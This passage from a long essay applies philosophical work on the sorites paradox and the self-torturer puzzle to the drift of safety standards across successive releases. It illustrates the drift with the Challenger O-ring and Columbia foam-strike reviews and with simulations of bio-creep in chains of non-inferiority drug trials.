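Degree theorists say that truth comes in degrees. Suppose "this version is acceptable" is completely true of the first version and becomes 10 percentage points less true with each update, until it is completely false of the eleventh. In the standard degree logic, each claim that "if this version is acceptable, so is the next" is then 90% true. This explains why every step looks convincing, and why ten of them can lead from a complete truth to a complete falsehood.

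A reviewer could apply this by recording how much each approval gives away, as in a cumulative budget. But the numbers are hard to justify, because no test measures whether a statement is 70% or 80% true. Adding a middle category doesn't solve the problem either. If a board sorts releases into acceptable, borderline and unacceptable, it has two vague boundaries instead of one, and a chain of small steps can cross both.

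Diana Raffman, whose theory the encyclopedia describes, thinks that a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places, and that choosing one of them is arbitrary without being a mistake. A competent speaker counting down from 60 could stop applying "old" to ballerinas at 33, 32, or 31.5, but has to stop somewhere. This answers the common complaint that any particular limit a review board sets is arbitrary. That may be true, but every other limit would be just as arbitrary, and having no limit is worse.

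### If the boundary moves when someone looks

Delia Graff (later Delia Graff Fara) addressed the psychology of the paradox in *Shifting Sands* (Graff 2000). On her account, to be tall is to have *significantly* more height than is typical, and what counts as significant depends on people's interests. Two things are "the same for present purposes" when telling them apart would take more effort than it is worth. If a few grains fall from the scoop while someone is making coffee, it isn't worth counting and replacing them, so the two amounts might as well be equal. This applies only while both amounts are live options. When someone compares two neighboring items in a series, the comparison makes their similarity stand out, so the boundary can't fall between them. It must be somewhere else in the series, and it moves again when they look there.

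In one of Graff's examples, an art collector keeps red paintings in one room and orange paintings in another. She receives a painted spectrum from red to orange and decides to cut it in half. If she cuts quickly, she can hang the halves in separate rooms and truthfully call one red and the other orange. But if she examines each possible cut first, the paint on either side always looks too similar to separate.

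A predecessor comparison puts reviewers in the position of the collector who examines every cut. They are comparing two nearly identical versions, a full assessment of the newer one would be expensive, and the developer is waiting, so treating the two as the same is nearly always the reasonable choice. Reviewers will find it easier to decide where to draw the line before they see a particular pair.

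The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions doubts about whether vague words depend on interests in the way Graff claims. But Raffman also noticed that judging items in pairs differs from judging them one at a time. Versions 7 and 8 may deserve the same verdict *when considered together*, and so may versions 8 and 9. It does not follow that all three deserve the same verdict, because reviewers may shift their standard between the two comparisons.

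### If each step is valid but the chain is not

A more radical response changes the rules of logic. Asgeirsson describes one such system, by Elia Zardini, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*. In it, every step of the heap argument is valid, but joining the steps together is not. Zardini gives up the ordinary rule that whatever follows from a conclusion also follows from the original premises.

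The system depends on distinguishing direct reasons for accepting a statement, such as seeing that a man with no hair is bald, from reasons that come only from inference. Only a statement with direct support can be used to infer another. In the clear part of a series, each statement has some direct support, so the argument can continue. Near the borderline, direct support ends, so one can infer that the word applies to the first item without it, but not to any later item.

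For safety reviews, this amounts to the rule for anchored comparisons. A fully assessed version has direct support, so it can justify accepting a close successor, but that successor has only inferred support and can't justify accepting the version after it. Reviewers don't have to revise logic to reach this rule, since ordinary addition of margins also supports it. Zardini's distinction still describes well what a chain loses, because each approval passes on a conclusion without the evidence that first supported it.

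A few philosophers accept the paradox instead and conclude that nothing is a heap. The equivalent view about safety is that no system is acceptable, which would leave reviewers with nothing to decide.

### A review board on a forced march

The forced march is a spoken version of the paradox in which someone asks a competent speaker about each item in the series in order, starting with whether one grain makes a heap, then whether two do. The speaker has to answer every time and never reaches a point where changing the answer seems justified.

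A review board that sees one release at a time is on such a march. After approving release 7, it has to decide about release 8, which differs only slightly. If it refuses, the developer can reasonably complain that the board approved almost the same product a month ago. If it approves, it will face the same question about release 9, with one more precedent against refusing.

Courts have this problem too. Asgeirsson recounts an example by the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in which the law requires prosecutors to try defendants "within a reasonable time", and a row of defendants have identical cases except that each has waited one day longer than the last. One more day never seems to make a delay unreasonable. But a court that won't allow clearly unreasonable delays must at some point try one defendant and release the next. Endicott concludes that vague laws can't always treat like cases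 alike.

Raffman also observes that a speaker who finally calls one color patch "not blue" is then inclined to say the same of several earlier patches, despite having just called them blue. This is harmless with color patches. A board that refuses release 9 may similarly begin to doubt releases 7 and 8, but customers are already using those releases, so the board has to consider a recall.

The board can ask for a full assessment instead of saying yes or no on the basis of a comparison, an option the speaker in the paradox doesn't have. It can justify the request by pointing to how many releases have passed since anyone last examined a version on its own evidence, without claiming that release 8 differs importantly from release 7.

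### What a fixed limit solves

Some early analytic philosophers, including Frege and Russell, regarded vagueness as a defect that a precise language should eliminate. Safety engineers often remove vagueness by replacing "acceptably safe" with a number, such as the one-in-ten-million annual chance of catastrophe in Buhl and colleagues' example.

Graff's *Shifting Sands* illustrates why this removes the paradox. If Smith wants to make coffee, it seems obvious that one grain less would still be enough. But if Smith wants to use the coffee grains to tip a finely calibrated balance with twenty quarters on the other side, nobody would insist that one grain can't matter. Similarly, once a board sets a limit of 35, the tolerance premise is plainly false, because a version scoring 34 is acceptable and one scoring 36 is not.

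Differences accumulate even under a precise rule. "Approve any version within 2 points of the last one" is precise, yet it allows the eighth release to reach 36. Vagueness helps explain why reviewers find the tolerance premise believable, but the drift comes from adding up small differences. A limit prevents drift only if someone compares each version's own score with it. That requires evidence about the version itself, which a similarity argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

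Endicott warns that precise limits can also be arbitrary if they depart from the reasons for having them. A company could make a product more dangerous in some way that its hazard score doesn't measure, while keeping the score at 34. Reviewers would then have to judge what is acceptable overall, which again relies on a vague word.

### The self-torturer

A chain of releases is more like Warren Quinn's pain device than like the heap. The previous section used the device to show how an incentive can push every step in the same direction. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), the device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the wearer can't feel the difference between neighboring ones. At the start of each week, the wearer may try out and compare different settings. A wearer who takes the $10,000 for every step up ends up with $10 million, terrible pain and no way back to 0.

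The wearer prefers each setting to the one before it, from 0 up to 1,000, but also prefers 0 to 1,000, so the puzzle doesn't depend on where a vague word stops applying. Each step brings a benefit, as a new release normally does. Unlike the wearer, software developers can often return to an earlier version, although this gets harder once customers depend on the new one.

The weekly comparisons suggest that anchored comparisons alone will not prevent drift. The wearer can compare the current setting with 0 every week, and so can always tell how much worse the pain has become, but this doesn't settle when to stop because the next step still looks worthwhile. Likewise, a developer can measure the total change since the last full assessment, publish it, and keep making changes. An anchored comparison limits drift only if exceeding the margin has consequences.

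Quinn advises choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it, even if one more step looks better when the time comes. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, explains that Quinn would allow a change of plan only in response to new information. This would be a sensible rule for safety limits too. A board may raise its limit because it has learned that the hazard is less serious than it thought, but not because the next release is only slightly over it.

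The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman question how binding such a plan can be. If someone plans to stop at setting 25 but changes their mind and stops at 26, it is hard to say what they have done wrong. A board that waives its limit once, by half a point, may also do little harm, but the reasons for the waiver will be just as good at the next release.

White objects more broadly that planning can't explain the mistake of someone who never made a plan. A wearer might intend to stop before the pain gets too bad, take the money every week, and end up at 1,000. This person has broken no plan but has clearly gone wrong. Tenenbaum and Raffman locate the mistake in the whole pattern of choices. The wearer wants a relatively pain-free life, and no single step defeats that aim, but all of them together do. White's solution is to judge each choice by the plans it would have been reasonable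 to adopt at the start, whether or not the wearer adopted one.

A developer that never set a limit on total change therefore can't use the lack of one as a defense. Reviewers can ask what limit would have been reasonable at the time of the last full assessment and judge the current version against it.

### Why the self-torturer may not be a true sorites

The philosopher Luke Elson argues that the puzzle is a sorites after all, built on the phrase "worth $10,000". Early steps are clearly worth the money and late steps clearly aren't, with a vague region in between. On this view, the wearer should refuse the last step, even though the pain at 1,000 feels no different from the pain at 999.

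Asgeirsson disagrees, because the wearer can check each step separately. At setting 999, as at setting 0, the next step brings $10,000 and no noticeable pain. The wearer doesn't infer that step 500 is worthwhile from step 499 having been worthwhile. In a true sorites, later steps lack direct support and depend on earlier ones. That is why Zardini's logic blocks the heap argument but not Quinn's.

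Asgeirsson compares this with an argument by the philosopher Ruth Chang. It begins with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter, who is clearly less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable. A slight improvement in Talentlessi surely can't make them incomparable. After enough improvements we reach Michelangelo, who must therefore also be comparable with Mozart. Only the first comparison has full support of its own. Comparisons closer to Michelangelo have less, so the argument relies more on the steps before them.

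A chain of releases combines both patterns. Like the wearer, the developer has a new reason for each change, because every release brings new sales or features. The reviewer's reason for accepting each change comes from the previous approval, as in Chang's argument. A new full assessment gives the reviewer direct support for the safety claim again, but it doesn't weaken the developer's incentive, so a binding limit on total change is also useful.

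Elson's view is more plausible for safety than for pain, because an increase in risk that no test can detect still injures people, whereas one can argue that a difference in pain that nobody can feel is no difference at all. If ten million people use a product, and an update raises each user's annual risk of death by one in ten million, the result is about one extra death a year. No ordinary test before release would detect this increase. Twenty such updates would cause about twenty extra deaths a year. A developer who counted the expected harm of each update might therefore find that one wasn't worth making, even before the total became alarming.

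### Two kinds of slippery slope

Someone who dislikes similarity arguments might object to even the first one, arguing that if the board accepts version 2 because it is close to version 1, it will end up accepting version 50. This slippery slope argument can mean two different things.

Accepting version 2 does not logically commit the board to accepting every later version, because the board can accept one small change without believing that small changes never matter. Asgeirsson makes the same point about a familiar argument against abortion, which starts from the premise that abortion is permissible soon after conception and moves in small steps to the conclusion that it is permissible just before birth. The arguer hopes we will reject the starting point. But if we keep the tolerance premise, that one small change never matters, and reject starting points whenever a series ends badly, we'll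 have to conclude that nothing is permissible. It makes more sense to reject the tolerance premise, and the argument doesn't work without it.

The objection can be sound as a prediction that a board which accepts version 2 in this way will probably accept the others too, even though logic does not require it to. Whether the board does so depends on its incentives, how much weight it gives to precedent, and whether anyone has the authority to call for a full assessment. A board with a fixed limit and a record of refusing releases is less likely to keep accepting new versions than one that has approved every release. Finding out how often real reviewers do this requires studying what organizations did after they accepted their first small departure from a standard.

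## Normalization of deviance: when the standard moves

NASA's space shuttle program is an unusually well-documented case of an organization accepting one departure from its own standard and then larger ones. On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known for four years that gas could burn the rubber seals in these joints but had kept approving launches.

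In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened. She called it normalization of deviance, meaning that a group comes to treat departures from its own standard as normal because no harm has followed. Vaughan wrote that engineers and managers "together developed a definition of the situation" that let them carry on despite repeated evidence of a fault (quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*).

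Vaughan describes a cycle that repeated from launch to launch. Engineers found a sign of danger, officials formally acknowledged it, the engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The standard for each review was whatever officials had accepted after the previous one.

The standard can drift even if the hardware stays the same. In the type of joint that failed on Challenger, the deepest burn found before the accident occurred on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Later burns in those joints were shallower, but reviewers became willing to approve more damage.

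### A joint based on an older rocket

The booster design began with a similarity argument. *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter in the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, explains that Thiokol based the design on the Titan III, a very reliable Air Force rocket. Both rockets had steel cases stacked end to end, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. The shuttle had two rings in each joint instead of the Titan's one, which looked like an improvement.

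But although the two rockets had similar general layouts, they differed in their joints, the part that mattered most for this hazard. The insulation of neighboring Titan cases fitted tightly together and held back the hot gas, whereas the shuttle had only a layer of putty in front of its O-rings. The shuttle's joint also bent more easily under pressure.

Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. Thiokol had calculated that the joint would close under pressure, but in a 1977 test it opened. The NASA engineer Leon Ray called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", and in January 1978 he drafted a memo warning of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". Thiokol's engineers didn't think the opening would cause significant problems, and the basic design stayed the same.

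NASA's rules required most shuttle systems to survive the failure of one part. At first NASA counted the second O-ring as the backup that satisfied this rule. In December 1982, after more tests, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. NASA waived the rule for this joint in March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Even so, Thiokol and Marshall kept citing the backup ring in launch reviews.

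### How burned seals became normal

After each flight, engineers took the recovered boosters apart and inspected them. Before each launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings that started with the contractor and ended at NASA headquarters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems* describes the inspection findings and how the reviews treated them. The table below shows the deepest erosion of a primary O-ring, the first of two in each joint, on selected flights. Field joints connect the booster's cases to each other, and nozzle joints connect the nozzle to the last case.

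| Flight | Deepest erosion (inches) | Treatment in later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2, November 1981 | 0.053, field joint | Not mentioned before the next flight |
| 10, February 1984 | 0.040, field joint | "Acceptable" |
| 12, August 1984 | 0.046, nozzle joint | "Allowable" |
| 15, January 1985 | 0.038, field joint | "Acceptable risk" |
| 16, April 1985 | 0.068, nozzle joint | Never mentioned |
| 17, April 1985 | 0.171, nozzle joint | "Closed" after a change to the leak test |
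| 20, August 1985 | 0.064, nozzle joint | "Within experience base" |
| 22, October 1985 | 0.075, nozzle joint | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 23, November 1985 | 0.039, nozzle joint | Headquarters told of no anomalies |

Reviewers first discussed the erosion seriously after the tenth flight. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had still sealed at three times the motor's pressure. NASA therefore approved the eleventh flight and accepted that some erosion might occur. This changed the standard from allowing no hot gas to reach the rings to allowing erosion no deeper than a damaged ring could survive.

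The margin between the two figures was only about 5%. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, later told the Presidential Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. He had compared the deepest burn found in a field joint, 0.053 inches, with a test in which a ring survived the loss of 0.125 inches. A commission member pointed out that the launch reviews had relied on the much narrower margin.

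NASA headquarters asked for a formal review of the joints in April 1984. But it classed the request as outside the Flight Readiness Review, so launches didn't have to wait for the answer. By the time Thiokol presented its full findings in August 1985, the shuttle had flown nine more times.

One of those flights, the fifteenth, launched in January 1985 with the seals at 53°F, the coldest so far. Gas got past the primary ring in two field joints, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. An 18-page briefing at Marshall concluded that low temperature had made this more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way, but still called the condition acceptable. Headquarters received a one-page version that didn't mention temperature. It described the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" and cited the review for flight 11. The approval therefore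 relied partly on an earlier approval and partly on the secondary ring, which NASA had officially stopped relying on as a backup two years before.

In June 1985, engineers opened a nozzle joint from flight 17 and found erosion of 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum. The primary ring had never sealed, and gas had also eroded the secondary ring. NASA and Thiokol blamed the pre-launch leak test, in which technicians pumped air into the joint at 100 pounds per square inch (psi). At that pressure, the putty could hold the air back and hide a faulty ring. The two organizations decided to test later nozzle joints at 200 psi, and Mulloy presented the problem to headquarters as closed.

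Mulloy also placed a formal constraint on further launches. Under Marshall's written rule, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy told the commission that in practice the constraint meant checking whether the latest damage was within the "experience base" and whether earlier analyses still held. He waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last, while the written rule stayed the same.

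An experience base of this kind can only grow, because it includes the worst damage any flight has survived. The record erosion in a nozzle joint rose from 0.046 inches after flight 12 to 0.068 after flight 16 and 0.171 after flight 17. Reviewers treated the 0.075 inches found after flight 22 as familiar, though it would have been a record before flight 17. Unlike the steps of a sorites, these increases weren't always small. The erosion on flight 17 was two and a half times the previous record, and NASA continued launching with the same joint design.

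Challenger's last launch was outside even this experience. Its joints were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. The evening before, managers compared only the flights that had damage and saw no link between damage and temperature. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, but on all 4 flights at 63°F or colder. Thiokol had also tested how well the rings sprang back after being squeezed. At 100°F, a ring stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened, but at 50°F it lost contact and had not regained it when the test ended ten minutes later.

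Both the standard and the boosters had changed. NASA had raised the pressure of the leak test in stages, and the higher pressure left more holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. Nozzle joints had problems on 12% of flights at the lowest test pressure, 56% at the next and 88% at 200 psi. The early flights were weaker evidence about later ones than their number suggested, because technicians had tested their joints at lower pressures.

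### What a run of safe flights can show

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman objected to treating past success as a safety margin. The erosion on flight 15 had gone a third of the way to the center of a ring. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut all the way to the center, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three".

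Feynman compares this to a bridge. Engineers may design a bridge to bear three times its expected load, to allow for extra weight or flaws in the steel. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the normal load, the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three. The design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings weren't supposed to erode at all. Nobody understood why the erosion varied so much between flights, so nobody could rule out a burn three times as deep on the next one.

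The calculated limit on erosion was no more reassuring. Thiokol had fitted a curve to test data on a similar material, and some data points were twice as high as the curve. Feynman says this alone should have led engineers to expect some erosion to be twice as deep as predicted. The burn on flight 17 was 1.9 times the calculated maximum, although the ring had also failed to seal, which the model didn't allow for.

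Managers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The 24 flights before Challenger's last did little to settle the disagreement. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% if the true risk was 1 in 100 and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, so the safe flights favored the managers' figure by only about 1.3 to 1. Even if the risk had been 1 in 20 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been 29%.

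A safe flight is still some evidence of safety, but the damage found afterward was evidence of danger. Feynman notes that if the risk of disaster isn't tiny, engineers should expect to see some near failures first. Reviewers who recorded each flight only as a success left out much of the evidence it provided.

### Foam strikes and the "in-family" label

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. During launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA's original rules had forbidden the tank from shedding debris. On the first shuttle flight, in 1981, debris damaged Columbia's heat-shield tiles, and NASA had to replace more than 300. Over the whole program, shuttles came back with an average of 143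 gouges in their tiles.

NASA called such damage "in-family" if engineers had previously "experienced, analyzed, and understood" the problem. The label expressed a judgment that a new foam strike was probably harmless because it resembled earlier ones, which had done no serious harm. Each accepted strike then joined the family, so later strikes had more cases to resemble. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this experience base to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger and larger departures from the design. Under NASA's definition, managers could even count results outside the permitted limits as in-family if the program specifically approved them.

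The changes are clearest for foam from the bipod ramp, a wedge near where the shuttle was attached to the tank. When a large piece first came off, in 1983, NASA classed it as an anomaly that engineers had to resolve before the next launch. They repaired the damaged tiles and closed the case, but didn't address in their paperwork why the foam had come off. In 1992, after foam came off a different part of the tank, NASA for the first time launched the next shuttle with a foam case still open. By 1993, it was closing some foam cases because it considered the debris in-family.

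In October 2002, bipod foam hit one of the boosters. Managers had classed every earlier bipod foam loss they knew of as an anomaly, but they didn't do so this time. Instead, they asked for a study and postponed its deadline until after Columbia's flight. According to a slide at the review for the next launch, foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights, and the probability of losing foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board responded that it would be just as accurate to say that foam was as likely to come off as before.

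The 112 flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. On one of them, in 1988, debris knocked off a tile and exposed the metal skin underneath to the heat of reentry. The heat might have burned through if the tile had not happened to cover a thick aluminum plate. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would not shed foam on the next flight, but the board found that it had shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. Two of those losses had gone unnoticed until the board asked NASA to review its images again.

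The in-family system sometimes detected a sudden change. After a flight in 1997, engineers counted 308 hits, compared them with 71 similar flights and declared the damage "out-of-family". They found that the foam had started breaking off earlier than usual because of a new chemical used to make it. But they were comparing the damage with what shuttles usually suffered, and the original rule allowed no debris from this part of the tank, so a typical flight could break the rule without looking unusual. The attempted fix didn't work, and NASA eventually closed this case too as an "accepted risk".

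### Why the reviews didn't stop it

In *System Effects*, Vaughan compares the two accidents and explains why the warnings seemed weaker at the time than they do now. Some were mixed because clean flights followed damaged ones. After flight 12, for example, two flights in a row had no O-ring erosion. Others, such as the damage after the record cold of January 1985, seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

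Schedules and budgets also mattered. NASA stopped flying to repair clearly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but it was much less willing to stop for an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Vaughan adds a third cause, "structural secrecy", in which an organization's structure hides how serious a problem is without anyone deliberately concealing it. Senior reviewers depended on the project teams for information, and each level passed a shorter summary to the next.

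*Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, describes another failing from before the Challenger accident. NASA had required its contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe rather than safe. This reverses the burden of proof in a safety case and makes drift more likely, because weak evidence then favors approval.

According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan largely wrote the board's chapter comparing Columbia with Challenger, so the board's agreement with her isn't independent support for the theory. The board's separate history of the foam strikes is better evidence, because it describes the decisions on particular flights and quotes the documents behind them.

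The theory also fits some people at NASA and Thiokol better than others. Ray and other Marshall engineers objected to the joint from 1977 onward. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failure could cost lives, and called the policy of flying without fear of failure "mistakenly accepted". Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report that October with the word "HELP!" He later testified that he had believed Thiokol should ship no more motors until it fixed the joint, but that he had not told "the right people". These engineers had not come to see the damage as normal, but the official standard moved anyway because they had no power to stop a launch.

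### The objection from hindsight

Feynman compared the launches to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next. The Columbia board objects that the comparison only makes sense in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows the next shot may kill them, whereas NASA's staff judged each launch on its own and thought the risk was low. The objection is a good reason to be careful about blaming individuals, but it doesn't make their reasoning sound, because people at the time had already explained what was wrong with it. In March 1984, an engineer at another contractor warned Mulloy that the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's.

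A harder problem with hindsight is that investigators studied the O-rings and the foam because those parts failed. Every shuttle flight had many anomalies, and NASA accepted plenty that never hurt anyone. If we look only at accidents, accepting a departure will seem more dangerous than it usually is.

Feynman partly addressed this by also examining the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. NASA originally based its certification rule on the practice of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Before certifying an engine for a given running time, engineers had to run two samples for twice that time without a failure, and a cracked turbine blade counted as a failure.

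NASA loosened this rule step by step. It first applied the rule to separate parts instead of whole engines. After inspectors found cracked blades in a fuel pump that had run for the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that time the limit for those blades. The old rule required a limit well below the time at which cracks appeared, with half of the tested time held in reserve. Finally, officials argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

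Reviewers had therefore relaxed the standard for a part that never caused an accident. This is evidence that investigators didn't see the pattern only because they were working backward from a failure. But the engines belonged to the same agency and program, so we can't infer from them how common the pattern is elsewhere. We also can't tell from these cases how often it ends in disaster, because few people investigate organizations that relax a standard and come to no harm.

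### Telling learning from erosion

Organizations should sometimes relax their limits, because an early limit may be a cautious guess and keeping it after years of good evidence would be wasteful. When reviewers change a limit, it is useful to ask whether they did so because they understood the hazard better or only because nothing had gone wrong.

The turbine blades show how relaxing a limit can reflect either learning or normalization of deviance. A small crack takes time to grow into a break, so an engine may be able to run safely with cracked blades for a while. When Feynman was writing, the FAA was considering rules that would take this time into account, but only if engineers had thoroughly tested the materials and analyzed the cracks with established models, within the range of conditions those models covered. A limit changed on that basis would reflect learning. NASA wanted to allow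 for the same extra time, but Feynman says its engines met none of these requirements.

People who relax a limit will nearly always say they have learned something. NASA had a calculation and a laboratory test to support its acceptance of erosion in 1984, so it could have made that claim. Reviewers therefore need to ask what the new understanding predicts, and what they will do if the prediction is wrong. Thiokol's calculation predicted that erosion would never exceed 0.090 inches. When erosion on flight 17 exceeded that figure, the original reason for accepting erosion was gone, at least for nozzle joints. Treating the standard as provisional would have meant returning to the old one until engineers had a tested explanation.

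NASA and Thiokol did try to learn. They offered a explanation that could be checked, that the leak test was too weak, and they raised the test pressure to 200 psi. Gas still got past a primary nozzle ring on three of the eight flights whose nozzle joints had the stronger test. That test may have found some faulty rings, but it didn't keep hot gas away from the seals.

Reviewers can also ask whether they could have made the same argument after any flight that returned safely. The argument "The shuttle came back, so this much damage is acceptable" would pass after every flight until a shuttle was lost. An argument based on how the seal works should rule out some flights that would have returned safely, such as a launch in weather too cold for the rubber to spring back.

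A long run of successes can sometimes justify a new limit without a full explanation, if the run is long enough and the cases are alike. The Titan had flown with more than a thousand joints and no failures. If those joints were comparable and failed independently, a thousand successes would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 fail. For 24 shuttle flights without a loss, the same calculation rules out only a loss rate above about 12% per flight. The Titan's record was also weak evidence about the shuttle, because the two vehicles' joints worked differently.

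NASA had a process for updating its hazard analyses when engineers changed a design or replaced a part, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no process for updating them after something unexpected happened in flight. Managers could therefore tolerate more foam loss without re-examining the hazard, even though engineers had to re-examine it when they altered the foam. An organization could close this gap by treating a relaxed limit as a design change and requiring a written reason and a new hazard analysis before the next launch.

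## Chains of drug trials: a measured case

Statisticians can simulate a series of drug trials a thousand times and count how often the chain of approvals goes wrong. The shuttle accidents can't show that rate, because nobody can rerun the shuttle program. Drug regulators also work with written margins and stated error rates, so their approvals allow an unusually precise test of similarity arguments.

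### Comparing a new drug with an old one

A trial against placebo, in which some patients receive a dummy treatment, comes closest to a full assessment of a drug's benefit. Once an effective drug for a serious illness exists, doctors generally consider it unethical to withhold it, so developers compare a new drug with the existing one. The new drug may have fewer side effects, cost less or be easier to take, and regulators may then accept it even if it works slightly less well. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) explains that in such a non-inferiority trial, the new drug is presumed to be worse by at least a set margin until the evidence shows otherwise.

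The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) includes a worked example in which past trials found that the existing drug beats placebo by 13 points on some scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 16. The cautious estimate of the benefit is the low end of that interval, 10 points. If a new drug has to keep at least 60% of that benefit, it may be at most 4 points worse than the existing drug. A new drug that measured 1 point worse, with an interval from 3 points worse to 1 point better, would pass.

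Most of these trials have no placebo group, so the conclusion that the new drug beats placebo depends on the existing drug working as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. Statisticians call this the constancy assumption. It assumes that there has been no context drift, and it can fail if the patients or the rest of their care have changed.

In *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, Axelsson (2025) warns that the total loss of effectiveness can exceed the margin allowed in a single trial when each newly accepted treatment becomes the comparator for the next. Researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. With a margin of 4 points at every step, the third successor could have lost 12 of the original 13 points.

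### Eleven trials in a row

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated how often this would happen. Each sequence consisted of one trial of a drug against placebo, then ten non-inferiority trials of new drugs. They ran 1,000 sequences for every combination of conditions.

They measured a drug's effect as a hazard ratio, here the rate of an event such as death among untreated patients divided by the rate among treated patients. The first drug had a true ratio of 1.5. They counted a drug as ineffective if its ratio was 1.10 or less, and as harmful if it was below 1.

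A new drug was approved only if its trial showed, with 97.5% confidence, that it kept more than half of the comparator's effect on a logarithmic scale. The approved drug with the best estimated effect then became the comparator for the next trial. This rule limits drift because the permitted loss shrinks as the comparator's effect shrinks. If every drug kept exactly half of the previous drug's effect, the ratios would be 1.5, 1.22, 1.11 and 1.05. With perfect measurements, it would take three such approvals to reach an ineffective drug, and no approved drug could be harmful.

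The new drugs came from a pool whose average ratio was 1.50, 1.36 or 1.17, with a small, medium or large spread. When each drug's effect stayed constant from trial to trial, at most 6.0% of sequences included the approval of an ineffective drug. The 6.0% figure came from the weakest pool, with a medium spread and the smallest trials. More than a quarter of the drugs in that pool were ineffective, so a typical sequence tested two or three of them, and the rule stopped nearly all of these.

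In the middle pool, with the same spread and trial size, the figure was only 0.6%. The comparator's true effect tended to move up and down instead of steadily declining, and about 95% of approved drugs kept at least half of the first drug's effect. The false approval rate was still about twice the intended 2.5%.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson then dropped the constancy assumption. They supposed that some patients respond to every drug of a given type and others respond to none. In one version, the share of patients who respond varied randomly around 77%. In another, it fell steadily from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last, as might happen if patients who had found a suitable drug stopped volunteering for trials. The table shows the results for the weakest pool with a medium spread. Trials ended after a set number of events.

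| Share of patients who respond | Sequences approving an ineffective drug, 100 events per trial | 376 events | 500 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects constant | 6.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Varies randomly | 13.3% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Falls from 95% to 45% | 16.3% | 10.6% | 10.2% |

Larger trials reduce random error, so they nearly solved the problem when effects were constant. They helped much less when the responsive share kept falling, because the error then came from an outdated estimate. By the last trial, the responsive share had more than halved, so the first drug's average benefit would have roughly halved too. A drug with no effect would then be worse than the first drug by only about half of the first drug's original effect. That is roughly the difference the rule allowed, so a larger trial would just measure it more precisely.

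### New drugs drawn from just below the current one

In the simulations described so far, the pool of new drugs stayed the same regardless of how effective the current comparator was. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also tried a pool that changed with the comparator, so that new drugs were on average slightly less effective than the drug they might replace. This could happen if developers modify an existing molecule to reduce its side effects and lose a little of its benefit each time.

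With a small spread, the share of sequences approving an ineffective drug rose from 0% with a fixed pool of candidates to 23% with a moving pool, where 13% also approved a harmful drug. In both cases the statistical methods were correct and the share of responsive patients was falling. The 0% is less impressive than it looks because the fixed pool contained almost no ineffective drugs to approve. The moving pool began with equally good candidates, but each decline in the comparator lowered the quality of the next ones.

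When the new drugs varied widely, a moving pool reduced failures from 7.1% to 3.1% of sequences. Wide variation produced some much better drugs, and once one of these became the comparator, later candidates clustered around a higher level. The moving pool was therefore most dangerous when the steps were small and mostly downward.

### Treating an estimate as exact

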